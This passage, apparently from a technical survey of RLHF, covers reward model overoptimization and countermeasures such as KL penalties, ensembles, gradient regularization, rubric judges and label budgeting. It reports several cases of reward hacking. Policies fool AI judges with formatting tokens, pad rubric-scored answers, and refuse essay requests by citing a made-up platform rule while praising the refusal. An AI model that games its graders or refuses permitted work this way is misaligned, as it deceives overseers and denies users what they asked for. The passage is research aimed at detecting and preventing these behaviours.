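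Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit of refreshing. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the predicted true reward is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k).$$

With the same constants and $d = 10.3$, four rounds raise the gain from 3.09 to about 7.4. The first refresh adds 2.1, and the third adds only 0.9. This estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round add up to $d$. Refreshing doesn't change $\alpha$, so it doesn't reduce the loss from selecting on noise.

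*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models. A gold reward model labeled responses to 1,000 prompts per round. After one round, the true score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive, even when the reward model had learned only from the newest labels and so had no more data than in round one. Gains were small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

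Training the reward model on the labels from all four rounds worked best. Using all the labels would be a mistake in the straight-line example, because the best line through zero to nine checks still has a slope of 1 point per check. A neural network can fit both regions, and it benefits from the extra data.

The choice of starting policy mattered too. Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized in the second round and did not recover, with average true scores no better than zero in the third and fourth. A better reward model can't easily repair a policy whose responses have lost their variety. (Refreshing the policy's own training pairs is a separate matter, which also arises in methods that have no reward model.)

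Updating the reward model more often doesn't guarantee stable training. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 simulated human choices. In earlier versions, performance collapsed after some number of batches. Adding a small positive constant to every reinforcement signal prevented the collapse without lowering the learning rate. The complete method, which also chooses comparisons where the reward model is uncertain, matched offline RLHF with a tenth of the labels. Because the method combines several changes, this saving doesn't show how much frequent updates help on their own.

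### Correcting for the shift without new labels

When new labels are too slow or expensive, a developer can reuse the old ones. Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model on the original pairs but give more weight to those the current policy would be likely to write. A pair's importance weight is

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}.$$

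If the policy in the example now writes only three or four checks, the reweighted line awards 3 points per check instead of 6, which is more accurate for the policy's current programs. But no weighting of these labels can show that checks beyond the fifth do harm.

Two retrainings raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter summarization policy from 62.9% to 73.6%. The reweighting may not explain most of this gain. Ackermann and colleagues raise the exact weights to the power 0.001 because they vary so much, so a pair that has become a million times more likely gains less than 2% in weight. They also changed the KL penalty at each retraining to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate single-seed test, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary PPO, 67.5% with PPO and only the new penalty, and 71.7% with the full method.

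Other methods use the policy's new responses without asking anyone to judge them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) adapts the reward model to the current responses during PPO, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the reward model access to the policy's internal activations. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) trains the reward model further on groups of current responses, with a self-supervised objective. These methods may help the reward model extrapolate, but they provide no new evidence of what people prefer.

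### Restraining the policy

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and keep the policy where the model's scores are reliable, usually with a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like early stopping. The true score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, not on the penalty's strength, so a penalized run followed the same curve but stopped sooner. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Bai and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty had little effect.

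Early stopping takes fewer resources, but the developer has to recognize when the policy's actual quality peaks. The reward model's score keeps rising after that point, so the developer has to evaluate saved versions of the policy with something else. Using a second reward model, as Bai and colleagues did, takes few resources, although they caution that two models trained on similar data may fail in the same places.

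Ensembles average the scores of several reward models or take the lowest. If three models score a response 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6 and the minimum is 0.1, so taking the minimum gives far less reward to a response that only some models overrate. When Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds, averaging gave no clear improvement over the latest model alone, as earlier work had found for a single round. Taking the minimum worked better when the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million. By the fourth round it came close to a single model trained on all the labels, but scoring takes more compute because every model in the ensemble has to score every response.

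Gradient regularization, a more recent proposal, doesn't tie the policy to its starting point. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that true quality changes gradually between similar responses. A score that jumps after a trivial change is therefore probably wrong. They maximize

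$$J(\theta) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\theta J(\theta) \rVert^2,$$

where $J(\theta)$ is the policy's average score (not the grader measure $J$ used earlier) and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the restraint. The added term steers training away from narrow peaks, where a small change in the parameters would change the score a lot. To estimate its effect, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and compute the gradient again. In one setup this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

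The experiments used Qwen2.5 models and three kinds of scorer. The first row of the table below shows win rates against reference responses, and the other rows show accuracy on grade-school math problems.

| Scorer | Policy size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Answer-checking rules | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
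| AI judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

Without restraint, the policy trained with the AI judge lost almost all its ability to solve the problems. In the corresponding runs, a smaller policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and formatting tags, and the gradient grew as this began. The KL penalty helped in the reward-model runs more than Gao and colleagues' result would predict, given that every run already used early stopping.

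Ackermann and colleagues also offer an explanation for why moving the KL reference helps. Resetting it periodically raised a 1-billion-parameter policy's win rate on summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, though it made no real difference for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. In theory, the best policy after several resets is the same as with one weaker penalty, but weakening the penalty did not match the results of resetting. They argue that long training between resets leads the policy to flatter regions, where the reward model is more accurate. The gradient, the sharpness of the peak and the reward model's error did fall together in a test run. Their mathematical argument assumes continuous actions instead of text, so the support for their explanation in language models is experimental.

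### When the labels contain the same error

These methods mostly address errors that the reward model adds. If the labels come from the AI judge that prefers programs with reassuring comments, new labels from the same judge would repeat the error. An ensemble would not help either, since all its members would overrate the comments and even the lowest score would be too high. Gao and colleagues left this problem out of their experiments by treating the gold model's labels as the truth.

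A KL penalty can still help if the reference policy rarely shows the bad behaviour, as in the lie-detector experiment, where stronger penalties favoured honesty. Suppose 1% of the reference policy's programs contain the comment, and the comment adds 0.5 to the score. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the odds that a program contains the comment are multiplied by $e^5$, so about 60% of the optimal policy's programs contain it. With a coefficient of 0.5, under 3% do. The stronger penalty equally limits real improvements that add 0.5 to the score.

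How well gradient regularization works depends on the shape of the error. The method prevented the policy from exploiting the judge's systematic weakness for brackets and tags. But if almost any wording of the comment earns the same bonus, the policy can settle in a broad region where the scores are wrong but nearly constant. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour such a region, and that a small gradient would then be misleading, although they did not observe this.

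Early stopping limits the damage only if the evaluation does not reflect the judge's preference. A developer might reserve 500 of the 3,000 expert judgments for this evaluation and use them to assess programs from successive versions of the policy.

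## AI judges as live scorers and as labellers of fixed data

An AI judge that overrates programs with reassuring comments will do so whenever a developer consults it, but how much this affects the policy depends on how the developer uses its judgments. The table compares three uses of the same judge with the same instructions.

| Use of the judge | Number of calls | Delay during training | What the policy is optimized against |
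|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling fixed pairs for DPO | Set by the size of the dataset | None | No score of its own responses |
| Training a reward model | Set by the size of the dataset | Only the reward model's scoring time | The reward model, including any of the judge's errors it has learned |
| Scoring each new response | Grows with the length of training | The judge's full response time | The judge itself |

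In the summarization experiment by Lee and colleagues, the preference dataset had about 92,000 pairs, and the judge read each pair in both orders, for a total of about 184,000 readings. Reinforcement learning went through about 117,000 posts eight times, so having the judge score every new summary would take about 930,000 calls. A developer who restarts training with different settings can reuse the fixed labels but has to collect live scores again.

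Labelling can run on whatever hardware is free, but live scoring has to keep up with training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. Hosting such a judge took half of their 64 GPUs during training runs of about 120 hours.

### Early comparisons

In 2023, Lee and colleagues tested whether an AI judge could replace human labellers. They trained reward models on either human labels or labels from PaLM 2 L, a large Google model, and used them to train policies based on the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. Human raters preferred summaries from the policy trained with AI labels to the starting policy's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the policy trained with human labels, and they liked the two trained policies equally. AI labels did better for harmlessness, with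 raters judging 88% of responses harmless, against 76% with human labels and 64% before training.

One estimate put the cost of an AI label at \$0.06, using GPT-4's 2023 prices, and the cost of a label from a commercial annotation service at \$0.67. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher price of experts.

Lee and colleagues also compared direct RLAIF with the standard form, using PaLM 2 XS as the judge for both. Human raters preferred the directly scored policy to the starting policy 74% of the time, against 68% for the policy trained with a reward model. When raters compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred the directly scored policy's summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after a correction for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that direct scoring avoids losing information when a reward model is trained, and avoids relying on a reward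 model that grows stale during training.

However, the judge compared two summaries in one arm and rated one at a time in the other. When PaLM 2 XS compared two summaries, it chose the same position in 56% of pairs after their order was swapped. Averaging the two orders reduces this bias but probably leaves weak labels for many pairs. Rating one summary at a time avoids position bias, so some of the gain may come from the format of the question.

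In February 2024, Guo and colleagues compared online DPO, with PaLM 2 L judging fresh pairs at every step, with offline DPO on an existing dataset. Human raters compared the best policy from each:

| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

This difference is large, but people had labelled the offline pairs, so both the labeller and the timing changed. On summarization, fresh responses did not make up for a weak judge. With another AI model as the evaluator, online DPO beat offline DPO in 82% of comparisons when PaLM 2 L was the live judge, but in only 47% with a smaller judge and 36% with the smallest.

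Another of their tests is more informative about live judging itself. They ran online DPO but replaced the live judge, PaLM 2 L, with the reward model from their RLAIF arm, which had been trained on PaLM 2 L's labels. This version won fewer than 30% of comparisons with the version that queried PaLM 2 L directly. The test can't separate what was lost in training the reward model from what was lost as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data.

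A live judge is also easy to redirect. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer answers that were helpful and short, or helpful and very short, the average answer length fell from about 120 tokens to about 90 and 40, respectively. Human quality ratings also fell, from 4.08 out of 5 to 3.72 and 3.26, but stayed above the starting policy's 3.19. A developer can also relabel a fixed dataset with new instructions, but if every stored answer is long, the policy can learn little from the new labels about writing 40-token answers.

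This flexibility requires many judgments. Guo and colleagues found that the policy's behaviour changed visibly after about 2,000 steps, or 256,000 labelled pairs. At \$0.06 a pair, that is about \$15,000, nearly three times the cost of labelling the 92,000 fixed pairs once.

### Asking for answers instead of judgments

If the judge writes much better than the policy, training on its answers may help more than training on its preferences. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular training recipes used GPT-3.5 to write example answers and the stronger GPT-4 to supply preferences. Some of the apparent benefit of AI feedback could therefore come from using a stronger model.

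The experiment compared two ways of training a model on the same prompts. In one, the model learned from GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts and then trained with DPO on GPT-4's preferences for the rest. In the other, it only imitated GPT-4's answers. AI feedback usually raised win rates by over 10 percentage points compared with imitating GPT-3.5, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model tested, even though GPT-4 was also the evaluator, which should have favoured the model trained on its preferences. When GPT-4 also wrote the answers used in the first stage of training, training on its preferences added little or nothing.

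Sharma and colleagues illustrate the likely reason with a simulated choice among 100 actions. The teacher's actions rank around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Training on preferences between the student's own actions improves the student, but the data contains few excellent actions to reinforce, so copying the teacher works better.

The preference labels in this experiment were fixed before DPO began, so the result doesn't show what live judging would have added. The result also applies less as the policy catches up with the judge, because imitation offers no clear way to surpass the model being copied. If the judge writes much better programs than the policy, a developer should probably start by training the policy on the judge's programs, and ask for judgments once the policy can write good programs itself.

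### Checklists and rubrics

More recent methods replace one overall judgment with several narrower ones. A rubric is a list of criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight. If $s_k$ is 1 when a response meets criterion $k$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is the weight, the reward in *Rubric Dropout* (2026) is

$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a rubric for a date-parsing program gives a weight of 3 to handling invalid dates and a weight of 1 to explaining the accepted format. A program that does only the first scores 0.75. Lambert describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers. Rubrics can also supplement an answer checker. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalize faulty reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

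Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used such criteria to label a fixed dataset. For each of 130,000 user prompts, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model used responses of varying quality to write a checklist of the ways a response could fail. The same model then scored two responses from the 7-billion-parameter policy on each item from 0 to 100. The researchers averaged 25 scores per item. When code could check an item exactly, such as how often a letter appears, the program's result counted for half the score. They then trained the policy with DPO on the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item.

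The table gives results on two benchmarks of following detailed instructions. ArmoRM is an existing reward model.

| Source of the DPO labels | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 |
| Judge giving one overall score | 75.2 | 76.1 |
| Judge rating four general qualities | 74.6 | 80.0 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 |
| Judge using checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 |

When the same model, also sampled 25 times, gave one overall score instead, its labels made the policy slightly worse. What the developer asked the judge therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of judge. On the chat benchmark AlpacaEval, however, another reward model, Skywork, produced a clearly better policy than checklists did.

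Labelling the data once still took many judgments in this case. The AI judge scored two responses to each of 130,000 prompts, 25 times per response, which comes to 6.5 million scores for each item on an average checklist. But the developer could choose that number in advance, and training took only about three hours on eight GPUs.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) instructs a model to generate a rubric from a reference answer and sort the criteria into essential, important and optional ones, plus pitfalls to avoid. Reference answers seem to help. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with rubrics written from reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them.

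### A wrong judgment or a wrong rubric

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric has the wrong criteria. A better judge fixes only the first problem. For example, if a criterion requires a program to detect invalid dates and report them, a judge misapplies it by crediting a program that detects them but doesn't report them. If nothing in the rubric discourages needless code, even a judge that applies every criterion correctly can reward a bloated program.

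Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured both problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the live judge. A panel of three models from different companies, all more capable than the live judges, provided the reference judgments. On the starting model's medical answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% of all criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B wrongly credited 4.8%.

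Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly credited and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| Judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Most of the policy's apparent improvement late in training with the weaker judge was not real. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of the gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weaker judge in the same way.

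The stronger judge gave about a seventh as many wrong credits as the weaker one, but its errors were of much the same kinds. Both judges credited criteria that a response had only partly met, inferred claims that the response had not made, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. Breaking criteria into single requirements might prevent some of these errors, though the study did not test this.

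Even with the stronger judge, training exploited the rubric. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained medical policy to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the starting model on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

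Mahmoud and colleagues found a plausible cause in the rubrics. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% depended on whether claims were true or the answer avoided something. It is easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways it can go wrong. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while it met slightly fewer of the others. Their evidence is correlational, and they trained each configuration only once.

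HealthBench did not reveal this problem. Physicians wrote its rubrics, but about three-quarters of the rubric weight also rewards answers for including content, so a policy can raise its score by writing longer answers. A developer who evaluates a rubric-trained policy should therefore include some comparisons made without a rubric.

Fixed labels can teach the same kind of mistake, so switching from live judging to labelling does not remove the need to guard against it. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that training on checklist scores sometimes led the policy to write a high-level overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. They added a criterion to every checklist requiring a response to address the request directly and without excess information.

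### Accuracy on stored responses can mislead

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on stored responses, but Lyu and colleagues found that this poorly predicts whether the judge will be exploited. Liu and colleagues found the same when comparing judges with and without written reasoning. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. The Qwen3 judges then scored policies live, and the gold judge evaluated the results. In the table, 100 would mean perfect agreement with the gold judge on stored responses.

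| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell after an early rise |
| 14B, no reasoning, given rubrics | 89.7 | Fell after an early rise |
| 8B, reasoning, trained only by reinforcement learning | 86.0 | Fell after an early rise |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

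The 4-billion-parameter judge had the lowest agreement, but policies trained with it received much higher gold scores than those trained with the 14-billion-parameter judges. Lee and colleagues had seen a milder version of this with reward models. Human raters compared two policies and preferred the one whose reward model had been less accurate on stored human preferences.

However, the high gold scores did not mean good answers. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of the best-scoring policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found the same trick in all of them. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, the policy refused, cited a made-up platform rule against writing essays, marked the end of its response, and added a note praising the refusal. The gold judge accepted this even after the researchers changed its instructions to warn against the pattern.

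The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had played no part in training. GPT-4.1 judges pairs of answers on the creative-writing portion of Arena-Hard, where the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. Gupta and Joshi write that training with reasoning judges shifted the exploitation to the gold judge. The smaller judges may have picked up the gold judge's weaknesses by learning its reasoning, so that the same answers misled both.

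This weakens the common safeguard of checking the training judge against a stronger one. In *Rubric Dropout*, a stronger judge from another model family regrades the policy's responses every 20 steps to track how far the training judge overrates them. A growing gap is good evidence of exploitation, but a small gap can mean that both judges overrate the same responses. Combining judges doesn't necessarily help. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that a doubt shared by several judges became a refusal in the model they trained, and that using a jury of judges preserved it. A person who read a few of the Llama policy's essays would have noticed the problem at once.

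The policies in this experiment improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps before their gold scores rose quickly, which suggests that they found the trick through long exploration. A fixed dataset of ordinary responses would contain few fake rules for a judge to reward, so DPO on labels from the same judge would probably not have taught the trick. Liu and colleagues did not test this.

### How long a bias can stay hidden

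Nobody knows all of a real judge's biases, so it is hard to study when a model starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 27-billion-parameter judge and gave a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature: specific words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, or self-praise. They tested each feature on instruction following and on medical questions.

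The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It divides the odds of finding the feature in successful responses by the odds of finding it in unsuccessful ones, so a value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses. The last column gives benchmark scores for the same task. Without a bonus, training reached 33.3 on instruction following and 47.4 on medical questions.

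| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Specific words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Specific words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

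The policy never exploited the other two combinations, blessings in instruction following and the format in medical answers. Wang and colleagues suspect that both were too rare at the start, which would be low exposure in Lyu and colleagues' sense.

The policy exploited features sooner when they accompanied good answers, which fits what Egashira and colleagues found with trigger phrases. Self-praise took longest to appear on both tasks and then did the most damage. A developer who tested the judge in a trial run of 400 steps would have missed it on both tasks. Larger bonuses made exploitation start earlier but did not change the order in which the policy exploited the features. The experiment used a single small policy, and real biases may be weaker or less consistent than a bonus that the judge gives every time.

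Training logs can help developers catch such changes. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut and tests whether it has become more common. Without knowing about the bonuses, the agent flagged exploitation in all six runs, and its best version was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that examined each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

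### Choosing between live judging and fixed labels

Live judging is most useful when the policy needs to learn responses that the available data doesn't contain, or when the developer expects to change the instructions. The evidence that it produces better policies than labelling fixed data is still incomplete, because none of the following studies gave the same judge the same number of calls in both roles. Guo and colleagues changed the labeller as well as when the labelling happened, Lee and colleagues compared live scoring with a reward model but not with DPO, and the 2026 studies of rubrics and reasoning judges scored responses live in every arm.

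The case for labelling once depends less on benchmark results. An expert check of fixed labels stays valid for the whole run, and a random sample of 500 labels can estimate an error rate of about 10% to within roughly 3 percentage points. By contrast, in the live run with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share of newly awarded credits that were wrong rose by 26 percentage points. Fixed labels also let the developer set the number of judge calls in advance and rerun training without paying for more. But they no longer protect against a feedback loop if the developer uses them to train a reward model that scores new responses.

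For the developer with the coding model, a sensible default is to have the AI judge label pairs of the model's own programs once, using a specific checklist, and to have experts check a sample before DPO begins. Live judging becomes more attractive if the policy then starts writing kinds of programs that the dataset doesn't cover. With live judging, the rubric should penalize false claims and needless code as well as reward useful features, and someone should regularly read the highest-scoring programs.

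## Human feedback: cost, delay and the value of new labels

An AI judge can score every program a policy writes. People almost never do, because a training run needs more judgments than most developers will pay for, and faster than people can supply them.

### What scoring every response would cost

A run of 300 steps with 256 responses per step needs 76,800 judgments. At illustrative prices of \$0.001 per automated call and \$1 per human label, these cost about \$77 if automated and \$76,800 if made by people. The developer pays for human labels again whenever a run has to restart.

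The price of a human label depends mostly on how long the judgment takes. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked contractors to compare video clips lasting one or two seconds. Each comparison took a few seconds, and the researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about \$36 at the US minimum wage. Checking a language model's work takes much longer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how well people notice mistakes, giving raters three minutes to check an answer and ten minutes to check a program. Raters earned \$3 for checking an answer if they were right and \$1.50 otherwise. For checking a program, they earned between \$1 and \$9, depending on whether they were right and how confident they were.

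| Judgment | Price each | Price of 76,800 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing two short clips, 2017 | \$0.007 | about \$550 |
| Preference label from an annotation service, 2023 estimate | \$0.67 | about \$51,000 |
| Three-minute check of an answer, 2024 | \$1.50–\$3 | \$115,000–\$230,000 |
| Ten-minute check of a program, 2024 | \$1–\$9 | \$77,000–\$691,000 |

At ten minutes each, 76,800 program checks take 12,800 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. A developer can divide the work among many people, but not at short notice. Lambert reports that buyers must book raters for mathematics and coding weeks ahead, that a smaller contract costs around \$500,000, and that buyers should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. If a team falls behind schedule, it may have to keep paying for comparisons of responses from a model it no longer trusts.

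Developers usually score outputs with a reward model instead of asking people. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of what their agents did, but the developer still has to decide when to collect that feedback.

### From continuous queries to batches

Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and to control simulated robots. While the agent learned from the reward model's scores, people compared clips of its recent behaviour, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far. The number of queries per step fell over time, roughly halving each time the number of steps doubled.

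Christiano and colleagues also trained agents with comparisons gathered only at the start, to test whether the continuing queries mattered. The labels were synthetic, computed from the true score of the game. The agents performed poorly, and some behaved strangely. In Pong, for example, an agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They concluded that people generally need to give feedback throughout training.

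This is an early source of the worry about fixed labels, but the setting was difficult. The agents began by playing randomly, so the first clips probably contained little skilled play to compare. A language model writes fluent text before any feedback, so its early responses are more useful for training a reward model.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) made the same comparison with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model. Raters picked the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading each prompt over more comparisons. In the online arm, they judged responses from the changing policy, and the reward model was retrained 19 times during a run of 2 million responses. By halfway through the run, raters had to supply 75% of the labels planned for after its start, and training paused if they fell behind.

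| Task | Labels in each arm | Raters preferred the online policy |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a story cheerfully | 5,000 | 50% |
| Continuing a story descriptively | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summarizing Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summarizing news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

Continuing to query raters made no difference for style but seemed to help with summaries. The summary results are noisy, though. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit posts instead of 64%. In the same evaluation, raters preferred a policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 by 60% to 40%, and training on fewer labels is unlikely to have caused that preference. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that a related gap in an automatic measure of word overlap may be largely noise, since repeating runs with human raters was expensive.

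Collecting labels live caused problems of its own. A bug in data collection, reward modelling or policy training would break all three. By the time the annotation company had identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. In one run, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, and the policy learned to write the sexually explicit text that raters had been told to rate poorly. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished.

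Poor quality control also affected what the policies learned. The summarization policies mostly copied whole sentences, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones on 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. Copying kept the summaries accurate, but the researchers had wanted more than copying. The researchers suspect that some raters judged accuracy quickly by checking for copying, and that their own team missed this because live collection moved so fast.

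Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect labels in batches from then on. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues did this in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), sending large batches of comparisons to raters and retraining on everything collected so far. They call this "offline", although later batches included responses from newer policies. They also trained the raters, answered their questions in a shared chat room and gave them regular feedback. The raters then agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). Batching made the supervision easier, but we can't attribute the improvement to batching alone because both the schedule and the supervision changed.

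Collecting the dataset of about 65,000 comparisons at this quality took raters thousands of hours. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points, so a developer who buys more labels should care about which responses those labels cover.

### Choosing what to ask

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues compared four ways of using a labelling budget. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, each labelled with one choice between two responses. In all four methods, including the offline one, a reward model scored the policy's new responses during training, as a proxy for the feedback source. The methods differed in where the labelled responses came from and how often the models were updated.

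| Arm | Responses compared | Update schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the starting policy | Once, after all the labels have arrived |
| Periodic | Two from the latest policy | After every 25,600 labels, retraining both models from their starting points |
| Online | Two chosen at random from 16 by the current policy | After every 64 labels |
| Uncertainty-guided | The two of 16 whose comparison the reward model is least sure about | After every 64 labels |

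The offline arm did worst and the uncertainty-guided arm did best. The uncertainty-guided policy, trained with fewer than 20,000 labels, won as often against the starting policy as the offline policy trained with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from fresh labels, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than the offline arm but much worse than the online arm, so the reward model was still needed even with fresh labels.

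The uncertainty-guided arm selects its queries using an ensemble of 100 small networks attached to the reward model. Each network has a fixed random part and a part that learns from the rater's choices. The networks' predictions tend to be similar where past labels have settled a question and to differ elsewhere. For each prompt, the policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs. Every network predicts the probability that the first response in a pair will win, and the pair with the highest variance among these predictions goes to the rater.

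Suppose all the members give one pair a 50% chance, while for another pair half of them predict 90% and half predict 10%. The average is 50% in both cases, but the variances are 0 and 0.16. Another label for the first pair would add little information because the members all make the same prediction. A label for the second pair would show which half is wrong. In an example from the paper, the task is to classify a passage about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

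Selection by disagreement does not always help. Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule with an ensemble of three and found that it made performance worse on some tasks than asking at random. Choosing among 16 responses also can't help if none of them shows the behaviour that the developer wants. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change what the policy writes instead. They add a bonus to its training objective for responses unlike those in past comparisons:

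$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}.$$

Here $\psi$ lists the differences between two responses' features, $V$ is a matrix that accumulates such differences from past comparisons, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. If the only feature is whether a program checks for a rare error, and $V$ starts at 1, the bonus is $\gamma$ before raters have compared a program that has the check with one that doesn't. It falls to $\gamma/2$ after three such comparisons and to $\gamma/10$ after 99. The bonus therefore rewards the policy for continuing to write kinds of programs that raters have seldom compared, even if a few early labels favored other programs. Zhang, Tang and colleagues report better results than earlier exploration methods on several benchmarks.

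### When a new label is worth its price

The tenfold saving that Asghari and colleagues report gives a simple break-even point. Let $n_{\text{off}}$ and $n_{\text{on}}$ be the numbers of offline and online labels needed for the same performance, $c_{\text{off}}$ and $c_{\text{on}}$ their prices, and $F$ the extra cost of running online, such as engineering and idle hardware. Online collection is cheaper if $n_{\text{on}}c_{\text{on}} + F < n_{\text{off}}c_{\text{off}}$, or

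$$c_{\text{on}} < \frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n_{\text{on}}}\,c_{\text{off}} - \frac{F}{n_{\text{on}}}.$$

If running online adds no extra cost, 20,000 online labels are cheaper than 200,000 offline labels as long as each online label costs less than ten times as much as an offline one. If offline labels cost \$1 each and running online adds \$60,000, the limit falls from \$10 to \$7 per online label.

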